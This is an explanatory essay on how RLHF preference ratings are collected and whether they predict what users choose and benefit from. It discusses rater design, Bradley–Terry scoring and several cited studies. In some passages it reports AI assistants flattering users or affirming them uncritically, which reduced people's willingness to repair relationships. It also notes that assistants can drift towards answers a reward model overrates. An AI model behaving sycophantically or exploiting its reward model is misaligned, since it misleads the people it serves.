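# Whether preference ratings predict what people choose and value, and what this means for reward models

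## What preference ratings are and what they are meant to predict

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This does not train the model to answer requests well, so developers train it further, and much of this training relies on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to train a second program, the reward model, to score any answer, and then adjust the assistant towards answers that score higher. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

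A preference rating is a rater's judgment of one or more answers. The rater may be a paid contractor, a volunteer or the user who asked the question. The rating can be a mark for a single answer, say from 1 to 7, or a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Raters usually don't know which person or model wrote each answer. Comparisons are useful because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can recognise one. Nathan Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that for both people and AI models, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

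### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the team sampled several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team then trained a reward model on these comparisons. In the last stage, the assistant answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the assistant's behaviour towards answers that scored well.

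In that last stage, a reward model replaced the human raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) explains that a learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that paying people to judge all of it costs too much. But training an assistant to raise its score can shift it towards answers that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score when the assistant strayed from the version trained by imitation. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the newest model's answers and fitting a new reward model to them.

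### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only which answer won. To get from wins to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(rA - rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. If raters prefer A in 70% of comparisons, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, and the score difference is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.85. A 90% preference corresponds to a difference of about 2.2, and a 99% preference to about 4.6. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its scores make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' points giving the chance that one beats the other.

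This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no probability. A high score means that raters would place an answer above its rivals, but the answer may still be poor. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. Lambert points out that the data have the same limit, because every answer in a comparison can be wrong, and the preferred answer is then only the least wrong.

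The formula also puts all answers on a single scale. Suppose raters prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons and B to C in 70%. The two score differences add up to 1.69, so the formula predicts that A will beat C about 84% of the time. Real raters may depart from this prediction and even prefer C to A, perhaps because that pairing draws their attention to tone while the others drew it to accuracy, and then no set of scores fits all three results. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists such cycles, along with drift over time and dependence on framing, among the ways human preferences violate the conditions for representing them with a single number. The formula also assigns a 70% result the same score difference, 0.85, whether seven in ten raters firmly prefer A or every rater wavers.

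Scales of this kind are much older than AI. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgment" that places items on a scale according to how often people judge one above another. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for analyzing paired comparisons in 1952. Christiano and colleagues brought paired comparisons to modern reinforcement learning in 2017. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the researchers had no rule for scoring. Other teams then tried the method on text summaries, and InstructGPT extended it in 2022 to open-ended requests from OpenAI's customers.

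### Human ratings beside other training signals

Developers no longer train on human ratings alone. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right and issue the reward. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, names human feedback and these verifiable rewards as the two main forms of reinforcement learning for language models after their initial training. A third source is AI feedback, in which a model rates the answers instead of a person, sometimes following written principles. Some developers also train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

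Human judgments remain a large part of this mixture. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two partner institutions, reports that training now often includes synthetic data based on written specifications, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published specification, and whether users like them. Companies mostly keep the weight of each signal secret. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about it, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown.

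Using AI feedback still leaves open the question of how good human ratings are. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) notes that AI judgments are cheap enough to outnumber human ones, and defines their bias as any departure from what human raters would have preferred. Human ratings therefore remain the standard, and an AI judge that imitates them well also reproduces their errors. Automatic checks avoid this problem, but they only work when an answer can be checked, and much of what people ask for can't be.

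### Four meanings of "preference"

Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him write to his sister, whom he hasn't spoken to since a quarrel over their father's funeral. No program can check the answer. People can still "prefer" one answer to another, but "prefer" can mean four different things here.

A **preference rating** comes from someone who reads two answers and marks the better one. Suppose the answers are drafts of a letter from one sibling to another. A contractor who rates them has never met either sibling and will not have to live with the consequences of sending the letter. He will probably prefer a long, warm, well-written draft to three plain sentences.

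A person makes a **choice** when he picks one option over another and then gets, uses or pays for the one he picked. For example, a man choosing between two drafts of a letter to his sister has to sign the one he sends. He may well send the draft with three plain sentences, because she would see at once that he had not written the other.

A **user feedback signal** is a reaction that a deployed product records, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a return visit. The answer that scores best on this signal might tell the man that he behaved reasonably and that his sister owes him an apology. He feels better, gives the answer a thumbs-up and comes back the next evening to discuss her reply.

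**Benefit** is how much the answer helped him, as measured by an outcome or his later judgment. Perhaps the most useful answer withheld the draft and asked how his sister had experienced the funeral. That might have irritated him at the time, but he might have been grateful for it later.

The letter is invented but plausible. Anthropic reported that its classifier detected flattery or undue agreement in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the passage in May 2026.

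Experiments have shown that some of these measures can conflict, with ratings and intended reuse higher for answers that do worse on a plausible measure of benefit. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or did not. People with the affirming model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again, but they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, confirmed the effect on willingness to repair. This willingness is only a plausible measure of benefit, because participants reported intentions, not actual apologies,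 and some of them may have owed none.

People can also choose things that don't benefit them. Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found a group of about 50 cases in which people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and often regretted it at once. "It wasn't me," some wrote. Such cases were very rare in the data, but the method could detect regret only if the user came back and voiced it in the same conversation, so the count is a minimum. Ratings also differed with timing, as conversations in which users handed personal decisions to the assistant drew more thumbs-up than average, while those with signs that users had acted on its advice and regretted it drew far fewer.

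### Stated preferences, revealed preferences and predictive validity

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report in answer to a survey or hypothetical question, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people pick when the options are real and choosing means giving something up. A preference rating is a stated preference, often stated by a stranger on the user's behalf. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. A user who is given two drafts and sends one reveals a preference. Coming back another evening also reveals something, because the user gives up that time. A thumbs-up requires giving up nothing, so it is more like a survey answer.

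Treating the revealed preference as the true one would be a mistake. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice is not the same as preference and that a theory built on choices alone leaves out too much. A man who sends the first draft at midnight because he cannot face writing another has chosen it, but he may not have preferred it in any sense that should guide the training of an assistant. The users who wrote "it wasn't me" would probably deny that they preferred what they chose.

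A reward model needs data that predicts something beyond the ratings themselves, and neither kind of preference necessarily does this well. Psychologists who design tests use the term predictive validity for how well a measurement forecasts the later behaviour or outcome it stands in for. To establish it, an investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome independently for the same people, and calculates how closely the two correspond. With letters, raters would first compare pairs of drafts. Users with those same requests would then receive both drafts and send one, and the investigator would count how often they sent the draft the raters had favoured. A result of 50% would be no better than chance. The investigator could get quite different figures if the outcome were thumbs-up, or how well the brother and sister were getting on after six months. A set of ratings therefore has a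 separate predictive validity for each outcome it is meant to predict.

In the best-known InstructGPT results, raters preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured them at about the same rate. This is good evidence that one group's ratings predict another's, but the results include no figure for how well ratings predict customers' choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this gap, noting that their raters had not written the prompts, could misread what the writer wanted and did not see how an answer would be used.

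Later work has mostly not examined the assumption. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health uses of AI, cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their method descriptions omit even the rate at which raters agreed with each other. That rate is far easier to measure than whether the ratings predict what people later do.

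## Choosing the raters, the prompts and the question

A developer who collects preference ratings has to decide where the prompts come from, which models answer them, who judges the answers and how to ask the question. Survey designers face similar decisions, and D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly a survey and needs the same scrutiny. They read OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards and found too little for outsiders to evaluate the process properly. Most public knowledge of the details therefore comes from research datasets. According to Lambert, the largest recent sets of human comparisons released for training models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

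### Prompts and answers

Raters can write the prompts, or the developer can take them from real use. Raters can cover topics that users rarely raise, and they know what they wanted from the prompts they wrote. But people who invent questions for a test may not invent the ones users ask. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 real conversations with AI models that search the web. They compared the prompts with two sets of questions written by experts to test such models. The experts' questions averaged 16 words in one set and 103 in the other, and nearly all asked for a fact. The real prompts averaged 57 words, and only 19.3% asked the model simply to look up a fact. The rest asked for analysis, recommendations, explanations and other help.

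Prompts from real users have gaps too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) took the prompts for *HelpSteer2-Preference* from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered. People may be more likely to share a conversation that impressed or amused them. The team also left out unsafe content and personal information, including names, which might well have excluded a request for help with a letter to an estranged sister.

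Lambert recommends sampling the answers from the model in training or a close relative, because comparisons between another model's answers may not cover the mistakes that this one makes. Answers from many models are more useful for ranking those models, which is why Miroyan and colleagues used 13. However, closely related models can give almost the same answer. Lambert shows two answers he received from test versions of ChatGPT that are so close in content that the developer would learn very little from a preference between them.

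The order of the answers can also affect ratings. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether raters favoured the answer they had read last or whether stronger models had supplied more of the second answers. Assigning the positions at random would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Contractors, volunteers and users

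Professional raters produce most of the comparisons used to train the best-known assistants. For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers about which answers were better. This probably made the ratings more consistent, but it also favoured people who already judged answers as the researchers did. Developers today often hire raters through a vendor such as Scale AI. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with data typically delivered weekly over six weeks.

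The other option is to have the person who wrote the prompt judge the answers. In Search Arena, visitors typed their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote for the better answer. Over about seven weeks, 11,650 people from 136 countries took part and cast more than 12,000 votes. Miroyan and colleagues consider it essential that the same person asks and judges, because nobody else knows what the question was for.

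To check that users were not voting at random, the team had three experts judge 100 of the same pairs. Leaving out ties, experts and users agreed 68% of the time, against 50% by chance. With at most 100 pairs, sampling error alone could move this figure by about nine percentage points either way. The votes therefore carry information, but the experts' not knowing what users wanted can't explain all of the remaining 32%, because outsiders also disagree with each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared one outsider's judgment with the majority view of three others on 500 pairs. They agreed 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side had called the answers equal. This makes it likely that experts would have disagreed among themselves about many of the Search Arena pairs. It doesn't show that users and experts agree more than outsiders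 do, because the tasks and scoring were different.

Users know why they asked a question but may not know whether the answer is right. Search Arena's users favoured answers with more citations. In about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Users' votes were linked almost as strongly to the number of irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.273) as to the number of supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and something else about the answers may explain them. Still, many users probably did not open the links, and a contractor told to check them might have noticed the irrelevant citations. Lambert, crediting the AI researcher John Schulman, also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

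A private question has only one asker, but several contractors can judge the same pair of answers, which lets the developer measure how far they agree. Conversations are hard to run without the asker, because when a rater judges every answer, the conversation normally continues from the one he preferred, and someone has to write the next message on the spot. It therefore seems sensible to ask users whether an answer met their need, and trained outsiders whether it was correct. The developer can then record the two judgments separately.

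### Guidelines and the wording of the question

Wang and colleagues told their raters to judge answers first on how well they followed the prompt's instructions, then on factual correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Raters had to search the internet when they were unsure of a fact. They were to favour answers that challenged a question's false assumptions, and answers that admitted uncertainty when nobody could answer the question definitively. If two answers seemed otherwise equal, raters were to choose the shorter one.

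Such rules save raters from inventing their own and make different raters' judgments easier to compare. But they change what the ratings mean. A rater who likes the longer of two otherwise equal answers has to mark the shorter one as better, so the reward model learns from the team's view of length instead of the rater's.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, measured how far people will adapt their judgments in this way. Participants compared pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers tested two rules that people might use to compare routes:

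- **Partial return** is the number of points the vehicle earned along the route. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge by this.
- **Regret** is the number of points the vehicle lost by not driving as well as it could have. A route that collects a coin but leads away from the destination may do well on partial return and badly on regret.

The team tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. The first was to show the relevant figure for each route on the screen. This isn't possible in ordinary RLHF, where nobody knows the true score, but it indicates how far people can be moved. The second was to teach participants a rule, with worked examples, practice and feedback. In a follow-up, participants learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in a space game with different points. The third was to change only the question. Instead of "Which path do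 you prefer?", some participants read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to favour partial return, and others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to favour regret.

The table gives the share of judgments that matched each rule, for a comparison group without the change and for the group with it.

| Change | Rule | Comparison group | Group with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
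| Figures on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

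Showing the figures and training people in the same game moved judgments clearly towards both rules. Rewording the question moved them about ten percentage points towards partial return, but had no clear effect for regret. In another version of the game, with tunnels that led to random places, new wordings did not significantly move judgments towards the intended rule either, and one wording moved them towards a different rule.

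Training in regret also failed to carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants were tired, because they reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return. But their average difficulty rating was only 2.4 out of 7, against 1.2 in the other group. The comparison group also followed regret quite closely without training, so there was less room to improve.

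Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. So people who had learned partial return in the same game followed it in three quarters of their judgments despite having real doubts about it. The reward model fitted to those judgments also did worse than the one fitted to the comparison group's judgments, although most of the other changes led to better reward models.

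The study has limits for someone collecting ratings of chat answers. Its groups had only nine or ten people each, except in the display experiment, which had about 40 per group. The participants also judged routes, and the difference between the two rules largely disappears when a rater judges a single answer. But raters who can learn to apply a rule about routes can probably learn to apply one about length or formatting, whether or not they agree with it. If raters agree more after training, this may only show that they have learned the guidelines, and it doesn't show that users would agree with them.

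To allow for this, a developer can word the question to match the outcome the ratings are meant to predict, so that raters of the two letters answer "Which would you send?" and not just "Which is better?" The developer can also have a small group answer the plain question without training, to show how much the guidelines changed the answers, and ask raters to report when they followed a rule against their own judgment. What raters know about the purpose of the work also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their judgments because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes to teach it a norm they did not follow themselves.

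### What the rater sees and how he answers

Besides the prompt and the answers, a rater's screen may have space for notes and a score for the whole conversation. Lambert calls the design of these screens more of an art than a science, because little research exists on how small changes affect people. He suggests that even speed can matter, because users may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. Whether raters see the answers side by side or one at a time also matters, but the most visible decision is what form their ratings take.

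The simplest form is a forced comparison, in which the rater has to pick A or B. It is quick, and he can't avoid a hard decision by calling the answers equal, but it also produces a winner when he sees no difference. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option so that raters would look harder for small differences, but some still commented that both answers were equally good. Such cases show up as disagreement when several people rate each pair, but a single rater's guess looks the same as a firm preference, so it seems better to allow ties when there is only one rater.

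Ties create a different problem in training because the usual way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model needs a winner. Bansal and colleagues therefore removed the ties before fitting their reward model. This keeps guesses out of the data but throws away the information that two answers were about equally good.

Another useful option is "neither answer is valid". Wang and colleagues gave their raters an example that asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on the season. Asking which answer is better would be pointless. The team excluded these judgments from training, but a developer can still use them to find prompts the model can't handle.

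Raters can also say how much better one answer is. Lambert gives examples of scales with five and eight points, and notes that developers often reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser before training. Ratings of how much better an answer is are useful only if raters understand the points on the scale in the same way, so Wang and colleagues defined them. "Slightly better" meant that the answers did not differ in correctness or in following instructions, and "much better" applied, for example, when only one answer was correct.

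Ranking several answers, as in InstructGPT, gives more comparisons for the same reading time, but these comparisons depend on each other. If a rater misunderstands one of nine answers, the mistake affects eight of the 36 pairwise comparisons.

Raters can instead score each answer separately, which also shows whether it is any good. But people use scales differently and often give the same score to answers of different quality. Surveys of people's values had this problem long before AI. Wang and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which ratings and rankings gave similar overall results but captured different aspects of what people valued. In a study from 2000, forced rankings separated the items more clearly than ratings did.

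Bansal and colleagues tested the two forms on AI answers in 2023. People rated single answers from 1 to 7, and separately compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the ratings implied a different result from the direct comparison. That figure includes cases where one form showed a small preference and the other a tie. Many answers received the top mark of 7, which must have produced ties. Random answers, with all three results equally likely, would have disagreed 67% of the time. People using the same form agreed with each other 62.7% of the time, so much of the inconsistency comes from the raters themselves.

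Some of the difference was probably real, though. Looking at individual cases, Bansal and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to answers with more information, but focused more on accuracy when they compared two answers directly. The type of feedback used for testing also affected which reward model looked better. The team trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, both from an AI judge, and used each to select the best of several answers. The model trained on comparisons did clearly better when people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, but the one trained on ratings did slightly better when people rated the answers instead.

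### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons from the same raters, which made a fairer test possible. For each of about 10,000 prompts, three to five people first rated two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the answers, choosing from three degrees of preference in each direction, and wrote down their reasons.

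The two forms agreed much more closely here than in the earlier study, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference. This is partly because the team averaged across several raters and removed the tasks that divided them most. A rater who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 is also unlikely to prefer the second. But the comparisons still added information, because raters showed a preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had received the same helpfulness rating.

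The team then trained several reward models from the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model earns a point when it ranks the better answer higher, and its final score is an average over four categories of prompts.

| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
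| Comparisons, using only the winner | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with a final adjustment | 94.1 |
| Written reasons | 88.1 |

The weighted version counts a "much better" judgment three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. This raised the result from 91.5 to 92.7, about the same as the result for helpfulness ratings. Training first on ratings and then on comparisons raised it to 93.7. Finally, the team moved the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage had changed them.

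These differences are small, and all the models' scores are probably somewhat too high, because for each method the team saved several versions of the reward model and reported the one that did best on RewardBench. The gap of 0.3 points between the best use of ratings and the best use of comparisons is therefore little evidence that either is better. For some RewardBench items, GPT-4 rather than a person judged which answer was better.

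Another test gives stronger evidence that asking raters for comparisons directly is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues converted the helpfulness ratings into comparisons by counting the higher-rated answer as the winner. Adding these comparisons to the model trained on ratings did not improve it, and it scored 92.9. The team also trained assistants directly on each set of comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where another AI model judges the answers, the assistant trained on the raters' own comparisons scored 40.4 and the one trained on the converted ratings scored 32.6.

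Ratings let a reward model give scores with a fixed meaning, an advantage that RewardBench doesn't measure. A model trained on ratings gives scores from about 0 to 4, where 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, so a developer can remove every answer below a certain standard. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from -33.5 to 2.7, which don't correspond to fixed levels of helpfulness. For a developer who can afford both, it makes sense to collect ratings and comparisons together, since the rater then has to read the answers only once.

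Written reasons were less useful for training. A model that learned to write out reasons before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while a similar model that learned only to name it scored 90.0. The reasons may be more useful for checking how raters work. When an AI model classified them, 61.4% discussed correctness and 23.6% length, while only 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or a match with the user's style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that raters concentrated on substance, although people don't always know what influenced them, and a rater who liked an answer because it agreed with the user would probably not write that down.

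### Checking the quality

Researchers usually check ratings by giving the same pair of responses to several raters and measuring their agreement. Wang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Their version gives more weight to large disagreements, such as when two raters each call a different response "much better". Even with detailed guidelines and professional raters, agreement on the raw comparisons was only moderate, at 0.489.

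The team then cleaned the data in three steps. For each pair, they kept the three most similar judgments and averaged them. They removed the 10% of pairs on which even these three were far apart. They then removed another 22%, where the average rounded to zero because raters had leaned in different directions. This left 7,118 pairs and a kappa of 0.878. Most of the increase in kappa comes from the procedure, because keeping the most similar judgments and discarding disputed pairs raises agreement without making the raters any more reliable.

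The cleaning raised the reward model's score on RewardBench. The score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the team put the most divisive pairs back, and to 92.3 when they also used every judgment instead of the three most similar. But every pair in RewardBench has a single correct winner, so the test can't measure what the reward model lost by not training on the most divisive pairs. Some of the discarded judgments were surely careless, but others may have come from raters who, like many users, wanted something different from an answer.

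Developers also have to start checking early enough to improve the ratings. Lambert advises using a vendor's first weekly batches to correct the instructions, and expects developers to throw away more of those batches than of later ones. If developers also keep the raw judgments, with a code for each rater, they can later find out whether disagreements came from carelessness or from lasting differences between people.

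## Giving raters the context of real use

A rater can follow every guideline and still judge an answer under conditions that no user meets. Suppose a man asks an assistant for help with a letter to his sister. He knows why he is writing and may already have told the assistant about their father's funeral. He waits for a single draft and finds out whether it works by sending it. A contractor rating the answer may see only the man's last message, and compares two finished drafts without having to wait for them or send the letter. Each of these differences could change which draft the contractor prefers.

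### What the asker wanted

Real requests often leave out much of what a rater would need to know. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses 369 requests for web applications from a company's internal testing site, left after three annotators removed those that made no sense. Half were no longer than about 105 characters. The team classed 135 as clear, 134 as intermediate and 100 as vague, so 63.4% did not fully specify what the person wanted.

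A rater who did not write the request has to guess who the user is and what they need, and two raters may guess differently. Someone who asks for "a budget tracker" may want to track his own rent and food, or may be the treasurer of a small charity who needs something to show an auditor. If two raters disagree about which tracker is better because they had different users in mind, the developer may wrongly blame carelessness or taste.

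One remedy is a list of requirements. Liu and colleagues had three AI models propose criteria for each request, merged the lists by majority vote and asked experts to check them. The final lists averaged 13.8 criteria, none of which could go beyond what the person had asked for. Such a list probably makes judgments more consistent, but it can't include anything the person left out of the request.

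Users can often explain their purpose in a sentence or two. It seems best to ask them before they see the answers, because afterwards they might describe a purpose that suits the answer they liked. If nobody can reach the user, the developer can write two or three plausible purposes and have raters judge the same pair of answers under each. If the preferred answer changes with the purpose, a single preference rating for that prompt means very little.

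### One answer or two

Users normally see one answer at a time, while raters usually see two. Psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation, and people's preferences can reverse between them.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all of them stated the most they would pay. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

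| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen side by side | $19 | $27 |

The reversal as a whole was almost certainly not due to chance (p < 0.001), although the $4 difference between the students who saw only one dictionary could be (p = 0.1).

Hsee argues that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows a torn cover is bad. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore judged it mostly by its cover. Students who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, so they gave that feature more weight.

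Hsee tested the explanation with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All participants knew that less distortion was better. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that people who saw only one player offered more for the one with 20 discs ($256 to $212), while people who saw both offered more for the one with better sound ($228 to $204). Hsee then told other participants that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. With this information, people offered more for the player with better sound whether they saw the players separately ($222 to $177) or together ($222 to $186).

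Answers from an AI assistant also have features that are hard to judge when only one answer is shown. A user who reads a 400-word answer about mortgages with six citations may not know whether that is long or well sourced. The user can easily see that it is longer and has more citations when it appears beside a 200-word answer with three. A side-by-side test can therefore give length and citation counts more weight than they have for someone who reads only one answer.

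Comparison can also draw attention to something important. The number of entries probably matters more to a music student than the cover does, so the students who saw both dictionaries arguably judged better. Similarly, if two answers give different dates for the same event, the rater knows that at least one is wrong. This may be why the raters in Bansal and colleagues' study seemed to focus more on accuracy when they compared answers. It is therefore unclear whether side-by-side tests of chat answers exaggerate the importance of length overall.

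Another experiment is closer to the rater's position, because people compared two options for someone who would get only one. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 55 students to choose whether other students would write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate or about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. The researchers told the choosers to pick whatever would make the others happiest, and 65% picked the failure with the larger chocolate.

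Other students then did one of the tasks without comparing the two. On a scale from -4 to 4, those who wrote about a success rated the experience 2.41 on average, and those who wrote about a failure rated it -0.71. The choosers had expected the larger chocolate to give much more pleasure than the smaller one (2.67 against 0.47), but these students enjoyed the two about equally (1.65 against 1.94). The difference in size was easy to see when the chocolates were side by side but mattered little to someone who had only one.

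Findings about chocolates may not apply to answers, because users may remember how another assistant handled a similar question. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a scale, and these users would fall somewhere between them. A developer can test the effect directly by giving some raters only one answer each and checking whether the same answer still wins. These raters must be different people from those who compare the answers. The raters for HelpSteer2-Preference scored each answer separately but saw both, so their scores were still joint evaluations.

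### Votes during ordinary conversations

Showdown, a public ranking of AI models run by Scale AI, gives raters much of the missing context by putting comparisons inside ordinary conversations. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), registered users chat with a model of their choice in Scale's application, which occasionally offers a comparison. A user can decline before he sees any answers. If he accepts, his current model and a randomly selected opponent both answer his latest message, with their names hidden. He can prefer either answer, or call both good or both bad. The application then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the answer he preferred and suggests switching to the winning model.

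The user therefore has a real purpose and a real conversation, which he has to continue from the answer he prefers. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) adds that users are unpaid but get free access to expensive models. According to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown, the first real-world benchmark for voice AI*, Scale's later voice version moves users to the model they voted for, which should discourage careless votes. But Showdown's users still see two answers, and the votes come only from people willing to interrupt what they are doing.

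Showdown also provides some evidence about waiting time, because its text version displays both answers as the models produce them. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, after adjusting for length and formatting. Scale suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful work, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure may explain the link. The test may also understate how much people dislike waiting, since users can read the quicker answer while they wait, but in an ordinary chat they would have nothing to read.

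Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, a post from November 2025, reports how users judged the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5. This version works through a problem before it answers, and a setting controls how much effort it spends. Scale ranked 22 models and model settings, and each one's rank was one plus the number of competitors that clearly beat it. Scale calculated the ranks with and without an adjustment for length, formatting and loading time.

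| Reasoning effort | Rank with adjustment | Rank without adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 18 |
| Medium | 19 | 18 |
| High | 21 | 20 |

GPT-5 Chat, the version without reasoning, tied for first place when the rankings were adjusted for style and waiting time, and ranked third without the adjustment. Scale reports the same decline with increasing reasoning effort in both cases, but low and medium effort tie without the adjustment. The evidence that users preferred low effort over medium therefore depends on whether one adjusts for style and waiting time.

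Scale AI wondered whether GPT-5 ranked low because users were voting in the middle of a chat, so it had annotators write prompts specifically to test GPT-5 against other models and judge the answers. GPT-5 still lost to 11 of 12 opponents, winning between 25% and 53% of its comparisons with each, excluding ties. Each percentage is based on only 55 to 84 comparisons, so the three results between 45% and 53% are too close to call, but the other nine are clear losses. Scale reports 846 comparisons in total, although the counts for the individual opponents add up to 918.

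This makes it unlikely that the setting alone explains GPT-5's low rank. The setting could still make a difference, since the prompts changed along with it, the experiment covered only one model, and both tests showed two answers side by side. To measure the setting's effect, Scale would have needed judgments of the same answers in both settings.

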